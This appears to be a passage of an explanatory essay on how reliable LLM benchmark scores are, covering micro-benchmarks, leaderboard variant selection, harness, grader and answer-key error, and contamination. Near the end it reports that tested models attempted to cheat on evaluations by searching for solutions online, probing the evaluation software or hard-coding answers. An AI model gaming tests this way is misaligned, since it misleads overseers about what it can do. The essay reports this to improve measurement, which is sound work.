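Running a full benchmark is expensive, so some researchers instead run a small, carefully chosen subset, called a micro-benchmark. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested how well these subsets reproduce the full benchmark's ranking of two models.

The methods they tested choose items based on how earlier models answered them. Anchor Points groups items on which the earlier models' confidence rose and fell together, and keeps the central item of each group. tinyBenchmarks groups items using item response theory. The researchers also tried two other selection methods and two kinds of random sampling. They took results from several hundred language models on four benchmarks, used up to 300 of the models to choose the items, and tested the subsets on the rest. For each subset, they recorded the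 smallest gap between two models' full-benchmark scores at which the subset ranked them correctly at least 80% of the time.

With ten items, Anchor Points did best, but the smallest score gap at which it could reliably order two models was still 3 points on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), 3.5 on its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and 6 or more on BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA. With ten random items from MMLU, the gap had to be 20 points. With about 250 items or more, random sampling was competitive with the other methods, and all of them could order models two points apart.

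Ten items can separate models three points apart, even though the power calculation gave a requirement of 950, partly because the two 80% figures mean different things. Putting two models in the right order 80% of the time requires a true gap of only 0.84 standard errors, and a coin toss would be right half the time. Detecting a significant difference with 80% power requires a true gap of 2.8 standard errors. The chosen items also carry information from hundreds of earlier models. I would be cautious about relying on that information for a new frontier model, since the study's test models came from the same pool as the models used to choose the items.

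The models people most want to compare usually have similar scores. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, 51% of the pairs were within five points of each other on MMLU-Pro. Subsets of 25 items couldn't reliably order those pairs. Even with 1,000 items, 21% of the pairs remained too close for most methods to order reliably. Yauney and colleagues conclude that a tiny subset is fine for a general impression of a model, but that tracking small improvements requires a larger one.

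### Picking the best of many variants

Developers often train several variants of a model and release the one that tests best. Suppose ten variants are equally good, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, or about three points too high. With two variants the excess is about 1.1 points, and with 50 it is about 4.5. The winner's ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because it is calculated from the winner's results alone.

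Variants that answer the same items share some of their chance error, so the excess in the winner's score is smaller. As with tuned settings, scoring the winner on fresh items corrects for it.

In practice the variants will differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead will be real. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of two points, the highest-scoring of ten will score about 4.4 points above the average variant, and about half of that lead will be real.

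This mixture of luck and quality is at the centre of a dispute about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model i beats model j is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

where θ is a model's strength. The published ratings are a rescaled version of θ that resembles the Elo ratings used in chess, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

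*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test many variants privately and publish only the result they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. The paper discloses that several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the live site under different names. One copy was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

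LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the size of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects to a simulation in which private testing raised the best score by about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of the scores themselves. (*The Leaderboard Illusion* is inconsistent about this gain, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.) LMArena's own simulation put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, adds that the researchers' simulation did not separate finding a variant that is truly better, which the operators consider part of a benchmark's job, from benefiting from luck, which fades as new votes arrive.

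Much of the disagreement about luck is about the number of votes, since ratings based on fewer votes are less precise. LMArena's 11 points is roughly what the best of 50 equally good variants would gain if each rating had a standard error of five points. The intervals around Cohere's two identical copies imply a standard error of about 11 points, and at that precision the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 22. LMArena is right that the 17-point gap between the copies is within ordinary noise (z is about 1.1), but a developer benefits from that noise if it can publish the luckier result.

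Fresh votes remove the bias, but only gradually if the old votes still count. After 3,000 votes from private testing and 3,000 new ones, about half the bias would remain. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label such scores "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. By September 2025, its *Leaderboard Policy* called the scores "preliminary" until there were "enough" fresh votes, without giving a number. The platform is now called Arena, and its April 2026 policy keeps that wording and still lets developers test several variants.

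### How a few votes can change the leader

Even without private testing, a handful of votes can determine which model leads a leaderboard. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings in full.

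In an older set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough to change which model ranked first. The top two models were versions of GPT-4, and the removed votes were losses by the second-placed version to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a lot of influence on Bradley–Terry scores because the method gives a much stronger model a win probability close to 1.

Huang and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal would most change the ranking, and removing two at random would almost never have changed the leader. The result mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. The same is true of other close contests. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a set of NBA results. Ranks based on confidence intervals were also fragile, and some models lost sole possession of first place when a small share of the votes was removed.

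The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, was much sturdier. Changing the leader required removing 92 of its 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert voters and better questions explain this. They also found that rankings are sturdier when the ratings are further apart, so it may have helped that MT-bench compared only six models.

Collecting more votes makes the ratings more precise, but a new source of votes can introduce new biases. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the platform began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into head-to-head comparisons. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its statistical model. Without those terms, the extra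 votes would have distorted the ratings while narrowing their intervals.

### Many benchmarks at once

The announcement of a new model might compare it with another model on ten benchmarks. If the two models were equally good on all ten and the results were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A leaderboard of ten models has 45 pairs, so even if all ten models were equally good, we would expect two or three pairs to differ significantly by chance.

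The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten benchmarks, the threshold for each result falls from 5% to 0.5%, which requires a z of about 2.8. The three-point lead in the running example would no longer be significant. Holm's method is a little less strict and gives the same protection. It divides the threshold by ten for the strongest result, by nine for the next strongest, by eight for the one after that, and so on until a result fails. A developer can avoid most of the correction by naming one main benchmark before running any tests.

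Counting wins across a table is a poor substitute. Miller illustrates this with invented results for two models called Galleon and Dreadnought:

| Benchmark | Items | Galleon's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Dreadnought wins two benchmarks out of three, and by larger margins, but only Galleon's win is statistically significant, and it would remain so after correcting for three comparisons. Miller suggests that a careful analyst would lean towards Galleon overall. I think that goes too far. The results show that Galleon is better at the kind of problem in MATH, but they are also consistent with Dreadnought being seven points better at the programming tasks in HumanEval.

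Several small leads can also add up to evidence. If one model led on nine of ten independent benchmarks, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, even if none of the individual leads were significant. However, benchmarks that test similar skills aren't independent, and the calculation is invalid if the developer left out the benchmarks on which its model lost.

### Gaps that matter

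A statistically significant difference may be too small to matter. With 10,000 independent items and the same rate of disagreement as in the example, a lead of 0.7 points would be significant, but few customers would pay twice as much for it. With 100 items, a lead of six points wouldn't be significant, although a true gap of that size could matter a lot.

It therefore helps to choose in advance how large a gap would change the decision. Suppose a company would switch from A to B only for an improvement of at least two points. The interval for B's lead, 0.1 to 5.9 points, extends both below and above two points, so the company should test more items before deciding. It could switch with some confidence if the whole interval were above two points, or stay with A if the whole interval were below two, even if B's lead were statistically significant.

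The same gap can also mean different things at different points on the scale. Going from 80% to 83% removes 15% of the errors, while going from 96% to 99% removes 75% of them. For a company that has to check and repair every failure by hand, the second improvement removes a much larger share of that work.

Switching to a model with a higher average can also mean losing some correct answers. In the example, B solves 35 items that A misses but fails on 20 that A solves, which is 5% of the items A got right. Some of those failures may be bad luck on a single attempt, and repeated runs would show how many. A company that has built its product around tasks A can do may care more about those 20 items than about B's three-point lead.

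## How much does a score depend on the test setup and the grader?

Model B's three-point lead over model A was measured with one prompt, one harness and one set of servers. An evaluator who chose differently might get different scores from the same two models.

Suppose a model's expected score varies across reasonable setups with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the evaluator uses only one of them. If that setup happens to cost the model three points, it will cost three points on 100 items and three points on 10,000. Measured against the model's average over all the setups, the error in the score is

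SE² = S + V/n

where S is the variance between setups, V is the variance between item results and n is the number of items. Adding items shrinks only V/n. An ordinary confidence interval also contains only V/n, because results from a single setup carry no information about S. For a model that averages 80%, the consequences are:

| Items | SE from items alone (points) | SE including the setup (points) | True coverage of the "95%" interval |
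|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 88% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 72% |
| 1,600 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 20% |

More data narrows the confidence interval, but around the score for one particular setup. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same pattern when language models graded Chatbot Arena matches instead of human voters. Intervals based on a single grader and prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches they contained the average over all graders and prompts only 78% of the time.

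Whether S counts as error depends on the claim. A company that will use the model in exactly the tested setup can leave S out, just as a claim about benchmark accuracy leaves out the uncertainty from choosing the items.

### Prompts, harnesses and providers

Evaluators run even simple tests in different ways. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares four public software libraries that run GPQA Diamond and finds that each uses different prompts and that their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, those differences weren't statistically significant, and repeating a single setup produced a similar spread, so most of the six-point range could be due to chance.

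Prompt wording used to matter much more. Messing cites Sclar and colleagues (2024), who found that formatting alone could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. In Messing's own test on MMLU, four sensible prompts gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were incomplete. Messing excluded it, but counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the error variance from about 3% to 70%. On multiple-choice tests, answers the harness can't parse now look like a bigger risk than unlucky wording.

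For agents, the harness also determines what the model sees after each step. Epoch AI calls an agent's harness a scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. By comparison, an ordinary 95% interval for a score near 65% on 500 problems is only about four points either way.

Scores can also depend on how the tester connects to the model. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on the customer-service benchmark tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one. Epoch AI found that open models' scores on GPQA Diamond depended on which company hosted them. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through the best hosts and below 40% through the worst.

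Part of that gap comes from failed requests, which Epoch AI marked wrong if they still failed after up to three retries. It doesn't do this for the scores it normally publishes. Some providers also cut answers short, and one provider never received the reasoning-effort setting, so a model scored the same at all three levels. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to run a small trial and compare the results with the developer's published scores before a full run, which should catch the worst of these faults.

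### Computing resources and randomness

Agents write and run programs during a test, so their scores can depend on the computer they use. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings, ranging from a strict limit that stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended memory to no cap at all. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest limit.

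Fewer crashes explain only some of this. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but hardly changed the success rate, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by another 1.6 points but raised success by almost 4 points, because the agents could now use methods that needed a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing large software packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. A model that programs the mathematics from scratch can still succeed. Loosening the limit therefore makes the score depend less on writing economical code and more on using the available resources well.

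On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points, so the effect depends on the benchmark. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leaderboard leads under 3 points unless the setups are documented and match.

Even the same setup can give different results each time it is run. Computers round after each step of a calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. On a shared server, the order may depend on which other requests the machine is processing at the same time. If two words are almost equally likely, those last digits can decide which one the model outputs, even at temperature zero. An agent may then take different steps in the rest of the task.

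Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the combined effect of such randomness in 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and their standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. With that much variation, two runs of the same system will often differ by two points. Yuan and colleagues (2025), cited by Messing, found standard deviations of up to nine points at temperature zero. Averaging repeated runs reduces this error, but not the error from a badly chosen prompt. Anthropic recommends spreading the runs over several days because it has noticed, but not measured, that success rates vary with the time of day.

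### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. Its score compares a model's efficiency with a human baseline, so it isn't simply a percentage of games solved. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the benchmark's creator published scores for it from two harnesses, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

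| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. A model can write notes and carry them forward, but it has to select what to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue. Astra scored 34 points higher with these features and no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

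Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% with its developer's own tools for managing context. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison because the interface is the same for every provider. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% also came from that harness, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared it with the 99.9%. The jump from 7.8% to 62.7% is still huge, but comparing 7.8% with 99.9% means crediting the model with gains that came from the software.

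OpenAI had already argued that the common interface put its models at a disadvantage. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and its products keep it, so OpenAI can reasonably object that 62.7% underestimates what a customer would get. But 99.9% still isn't comparable with another model's score from the Standard harness. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia, so better software helps other models as well as Astra.

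### When a language model does the grading

Evaluators can't check the quality of an essay or a piece of advice against an answer key, so they often use a model judge, a language model that grades the answers. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked out how much error this adds when comparing systems.

A judge that takes half a point off every answer does no harm to the comparison, because the half point cancels. The problem arises when one judge favours a particular system more than other judges do, perhaps because it likes that system's style. Statisticians call this the system-by-judge interaction. With n items, m judges and r gradings of each answer by each judge, the error variance is

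I/n + J/m + C/(n × m) + R/(n × m × r)

I comes from different items being hard for different systems, J from judges favouring particular systems, C from judges favouring particular systems only on particular items, and R from judges grading the same answer differently each time. Adding items reduces every term except J/m.

Anand measures reliability as the share of the variance in systems' scores that comes from real differences between them. If T is the variance of the true scores, reliability is T divided by T plus the error variance. With a single judge and endless items, it rises only as far as

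T/(T + J)

Suppose the systems' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and the system-by-judge interaction has a standard deviation of 0.15 points. With one judge, the ceiling on reliability is then 0.09/(0.09 + 0.0225), or 0.80. Even with unlimited items, a test with one judge could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.42 points between two systems. A second judge would raise the ceiling to 0.89 and lower the smallest detectable difference to 0.29 points.

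To measure these terms, Anand had nine judges grade answers from 42 systems three times each. The table gives the ceiling for a single judge and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8, the conventional standard, with 30 items:

| Benchmark | Ceiling, all nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
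| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

The nine judges included a deliberately weak one, an old model, and a duplicate of another judge accessed by a different route. Anand therefore treats the results from the six current models as the main ones, and they are much less alarming. A good judge on a suitable benchmark may be enough, although the ceiling is lower when the systems are close in quality, because T is then smaller.

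Better grading instructions can help as much as more judges. The table's results come from a generic 0–5 scale. Switching to MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3 in a matched comparison. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the ceiling to 0.986, almost removing it, though that experiment used only 11 systems. In the same experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of this kind was 7.0 points, so an evaluator who always shows the same system first could produce a typical "improvement" from position alone. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results largely removes this bias.

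Judges can be highly reliable, meaning that they agree with each other, and still be wrong. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends checking judges against human grades on a representative sample. In Messing's Chatbot Arena data, averaging 1-to-5 grades across three judges and five prompts raised agreement with human voters from 67.0% to 72.5%. The gain is useful, but the averaged judges still disagreed with voters in more than a quarter of matches.

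A strict judge does matter when the claim is about an absolute score, such as the percentage of safe answers. Messing had three judges grade 141 answers to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the error variance, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. The judges agreed on most answers and disagreed mainly about borderline ones, about 6% of the total. If a developer has to keep unsafe answers below 5%, the choice of judge could decide whether the model passes. Other scoring rules can have similar effects. For example, METR's estimates change depending on how it treats attempts in which a model cheated.

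### One setup for every model, or the best for each?

The International Network separates the scoring of answers from the way evaluators obtain them. Scoring should always be the same for every model, since otherwise a difference in scores may only reflect a difference between graders. How far to standardise prompts, tools and settings depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

Testing every model in the same setup shows how the models compare when nothing else changes, which suits a leaderboard or a study of progress over time. Epoch AI recommends a plain harness such as mini-SWE-agent for these comparisons, and a leading product such as Claude Code for finding out what the strongest available system can do. Evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities need the second approach, because a capable attacker won't stick to a plain harness.

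Testing each model with the setup that gets the most out of it makes comparisons harder to interpret. A developer usually knows how to do this for its own model and may put less effort into a rival's. If so, part of its model's lead reflects the extra effort. A harness can also contain so much human problem-solving that its success doesn't carry over to new tasks. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, because keeping earlier reasoning and condensing a long history are general features that contain no strategy for a particular game.

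Someone choosing a product needs a score for the system on sale, and neither approach necessarily provides one. TNW reports that OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the security benchmark ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5% after publication, and that the higher score came from a reasoning level Sol doesn't offer commercially. That score may be a fair estimate of what the model can do, but it doesn't measure the product customers can buy.

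### Varying the setup on purpose

An evaluator can estimate S only by using more than one setup. In the example at the start of this section, 400 items in a single setup gave a standard error of 3.6 points. If the evaluator randomly assigns the 400 items to four setups, 100 to each, the number of answers stays the same and the standard error falls to √(9/4 + 4), or 2.5 points.

That design gives a better average but a poor estimate of how much the setup matters, because each setup has different items. Running the same items in every setup isolates the setup's effect. Messing recommends a small pilot that runs every item with every combination of prompt and judge. The evaluator uses the pilot to estimate the variance from each source, then spends the rest of the budget on reducing the largest. For the AILuminate answers, using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at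 nine times the cost of a single prompt and judge. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much as a single prompt and judge and reduced the error by only another 5%.

Repeated gradings measure a judge's consistency only if the judge runs again each time. Anand found that the provider's cache had at first returned identical copies for 99.8% of the repeated gradings, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

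Messing also reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks by 17 models in six harnesses. Beyond any effect a harness had on all models, its effect on individual models' scores had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which becomes about 4.9 points for the difference between two models. On a single harness, a lead of less than about 10 points could therefore arise because the harness happened to suit one model, however many tasks were used. Averaging over all six harnesses would lower that threshold to about 4 points. The leaderboard's published intervals, which count only the variation between repeated runs, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, while Messing's intervals, which include the choice of harness, separated none.

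These wider intervals suit claims about models across harnesses in general, but they are too wide for a company that has already chosen one harness. Averaging also makes sense only if every setup is a fair way to run the test, and the MMLU prompt that produced incomplete answers was not. With only a few setups, the estimate of S is rough, so it is better to publish the score from each setup than a single average with an interval that looks more precise than it is. ARC Prize now plans to do this with its two harnesses, labelling each result on its leaderboard.

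Publishing scores from several setups also makes it harder to choose a flattering one. Messing estimated how much a developer could gain by entering 27 equally good variants on a Chatbot Arena-style leaderboard and reporting only the best. With 3,464 votes per model, the gain would be about 10 rating points under human voting and 41 under a single model judge and prompt. Averaging across three judges and five prompts would cut the 41-point gain to 7.

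## What do wrong answer keys, leaked questions and saturation do to scores?

Averaging scores over prompts, harnesses and graders doesn't correct mistakes in the answer key, because every setup uses the same key. Suppose 6% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong. A system that always answers correctly will score 94%. To score higher, a system must give the same wrong answer as the key on some of the faulty items, and to score 96% it must do so on at least a third of them.

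In general,

score = a(1 − e) + m × e

where e is the share of items with wrong keys, a is the system's accuracy on the other items, and m is how often it gives the key's wrong answer on the faulty ones. With free-form answers, m is normally close to zero, because a system is unlikely to make the same mistake as the key by accident. The effect of a 6% error rate then depends on how good the system is:

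| Accuracy on sound items | Reported score | Share of recorded failures due to wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.0% | 11% |
| 90% | 84.6% | 39% |
| 99% | 93.1% | 86% |

The system in the last row makes a tenth as many mistakes as the one above it, but its recorded failure rate is still almost half as high (6.9% against 15.4%). Wrong keys can account for most of a strong system's recorded failures, though they hardly affect a weak system's score.

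Wrong answer keys can also reverse a ranking. A system that is right on 97% of the correctly keyed questions and has memorised all the wrong keys would score 97.2%, three points more than a system that is always right.

### What three audits found

In 2026, OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks and Epoch AI audited its own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. They used different methods to choose which items to examine, so the rates of flawed items aren't directly comparable.

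| Benchmark | Items examined closely | Flawed items | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because a model often failed them | 82 | at least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 286 of 731, chosen by an automated filter | 200 (agents' count) or 249 (engineers' count) | about 30% |
| FrontierMath | all 350 | 147 | 42% |

The items in SWE-bench Verified come from real issues in open-source Python projects. A model gets the description of an issue and the code from before the fix. It passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests, so the equivalent of a wrong answer key is a test that a correct solution fails. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

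OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark were the cause. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found material flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 49 problems, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. In another 26, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One problem describes a single bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three.

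The 59.4% covers only problems that were picked because models failed them. Flawed tests are one cause of failure, so the figure can't be used as an error rate for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, that rate would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. A random sample of 138 would then have contained only about 23 flawed problems, so looking at failures was a sensible way to find them. However, this method misses tests that are too lenient, because they let the model pass and the problem never enters the sample.

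If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The leading models scored less than three points below that, so these flaws could explain much of the slowdown.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents that could run the code then examined each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken. The resulting estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken assumes that the filter missed few among the other 445. A commenter on the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, who reported auditing the whole set, estimated that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable. That figure may be lower partly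 because OpenAI also counted tasks with tests so lenient that incomplete fixes could pass.

Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the leading model must have passed at least a third of those. It may have benefited from lenient tests, guessed an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, or remembered the original fix. We can't tell which from the score alone. OpenAI retracted its recommendation on July 8, according to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June.

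Benchmarks written by experts also contain errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, some of which would take a specialist days to solve. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 after human review. Together, these make up 42% of the entire benchmark, although the corrected problems did not necessarily have wrong final answers.

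### Leaked questions and answers

A model can pass a flawed test because it has seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was missing from the problem description. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

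A benchmark is contaminated when a model has trained on its items or close copies of them, or can find the answers online during the test. Contamination raises the scores of weak models most, since they would have missed more of the leaked items. If a fifth of the items leaked to two models with true accuracies of 60% and 90%, and both remembered every leaked answer, they would score 68% and 92%.

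OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem in SWE-bench Verified to check whether they had memorised any of it. GPT-5 had the official solution and 15 turns to draw out details, while another model judged how much the answers revealed. All three models had memorised some of the material. GPT-5.2 reproduced the essential code of one fix from a fragment of the problem description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem's details and fix from little more than its ID number.

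That is strong evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how much exposure raised the scores. OpenAI did not report how many problems each model had memorised, and a model may remember a problem that it could have solved anyway. If all 31 of GPT-5.2's unlikely successes came from memory, they would account for 6.2 points of its score, but the model may have guessed some of the unstated details.

Close copies are harder to detect than exact ones, because a simple text search misses problems whose names and numbers have been changed. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items to find identical passages, near duplicates and tasks that meant the same thing. A developer can do this for data it has prepared itself, but outsiders can't without access to the training data.

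Agents with internet access can also look up solutions during the test. Notes from the Circus quotes the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 finding: "Every model we have tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat." Some models searched for solutions online, and others probed the evaluation software or hard-coded answers.

Cheating by a model can leave a result almost meaningless. When METR estimated the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, it got about 11 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

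### Measuring the effect of a leak

Evaluators can estimate how much online answers contribute to scores by running the same tasks with and without internet access. Part of any drop may come from losing legitimate documentation, which a programmer would normally consult. Blocking only the pages that contain solutions, and reading the records of what the agent did, gives a cleaner comparison.

An evaluator can test whether questions leaked into a model's training data by splitting the items by date. Suppose a model scores 70% on items published before its training data ends and 58% on later ones. The 12-point drop could come from contamination or from harder new items. An older model, trained before either set appeared, can help separate the two. If it scores 60% on the first set and 54% on the second, about six of the newer model's 12 points probably reflect difficulty, and the other six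 may reflect contamination.

The method needs a lot of items. With 250 in each set, that six-point estimate has a standard error of about six points, or somewhat less because the two models answer the same items. The method also assumes that a change in difficulty affects both models by the same number of points.

A more direct check is to build a parallel test, by the same procedure as the first, and run the models on both. The best-known example comes from image recognition, where researchers had tuned their models on the same test images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet and a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they drew 10,000 pictures from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions.

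Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Chance could explain only about one point either way. The obvious suspect was overfitting, which here means that researchers had gradually fitted their models to the particular images in the old test. If so, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. In fact they tended to lose slightly less. On ImageNet, the results closely followed

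new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

so a 10-point lead on the old test became an 11-point lead on the new one. The order of the models barely changed.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. A lower score on a fresh test therefore does not prove contamination, even when its builders carefully copied the original procedure.

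### Are rankings more reliable than scores?

Statistical theory called for keeping test sets locked away, but researchers put them online and reused them for years. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt sees model rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks, because rankings often carried over from one dataset to another while accuracy figures did not. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset deliberately unlike ImageNet except in size, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Quanta Magazine describes Hardt as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

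Errors in a benchmark can make scores inaccurate without changing the rankings if they lower every model's score by about the same amount. This seems to have happened with FrontierMath. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose after the corrections while the rankings stayed broadly similar.

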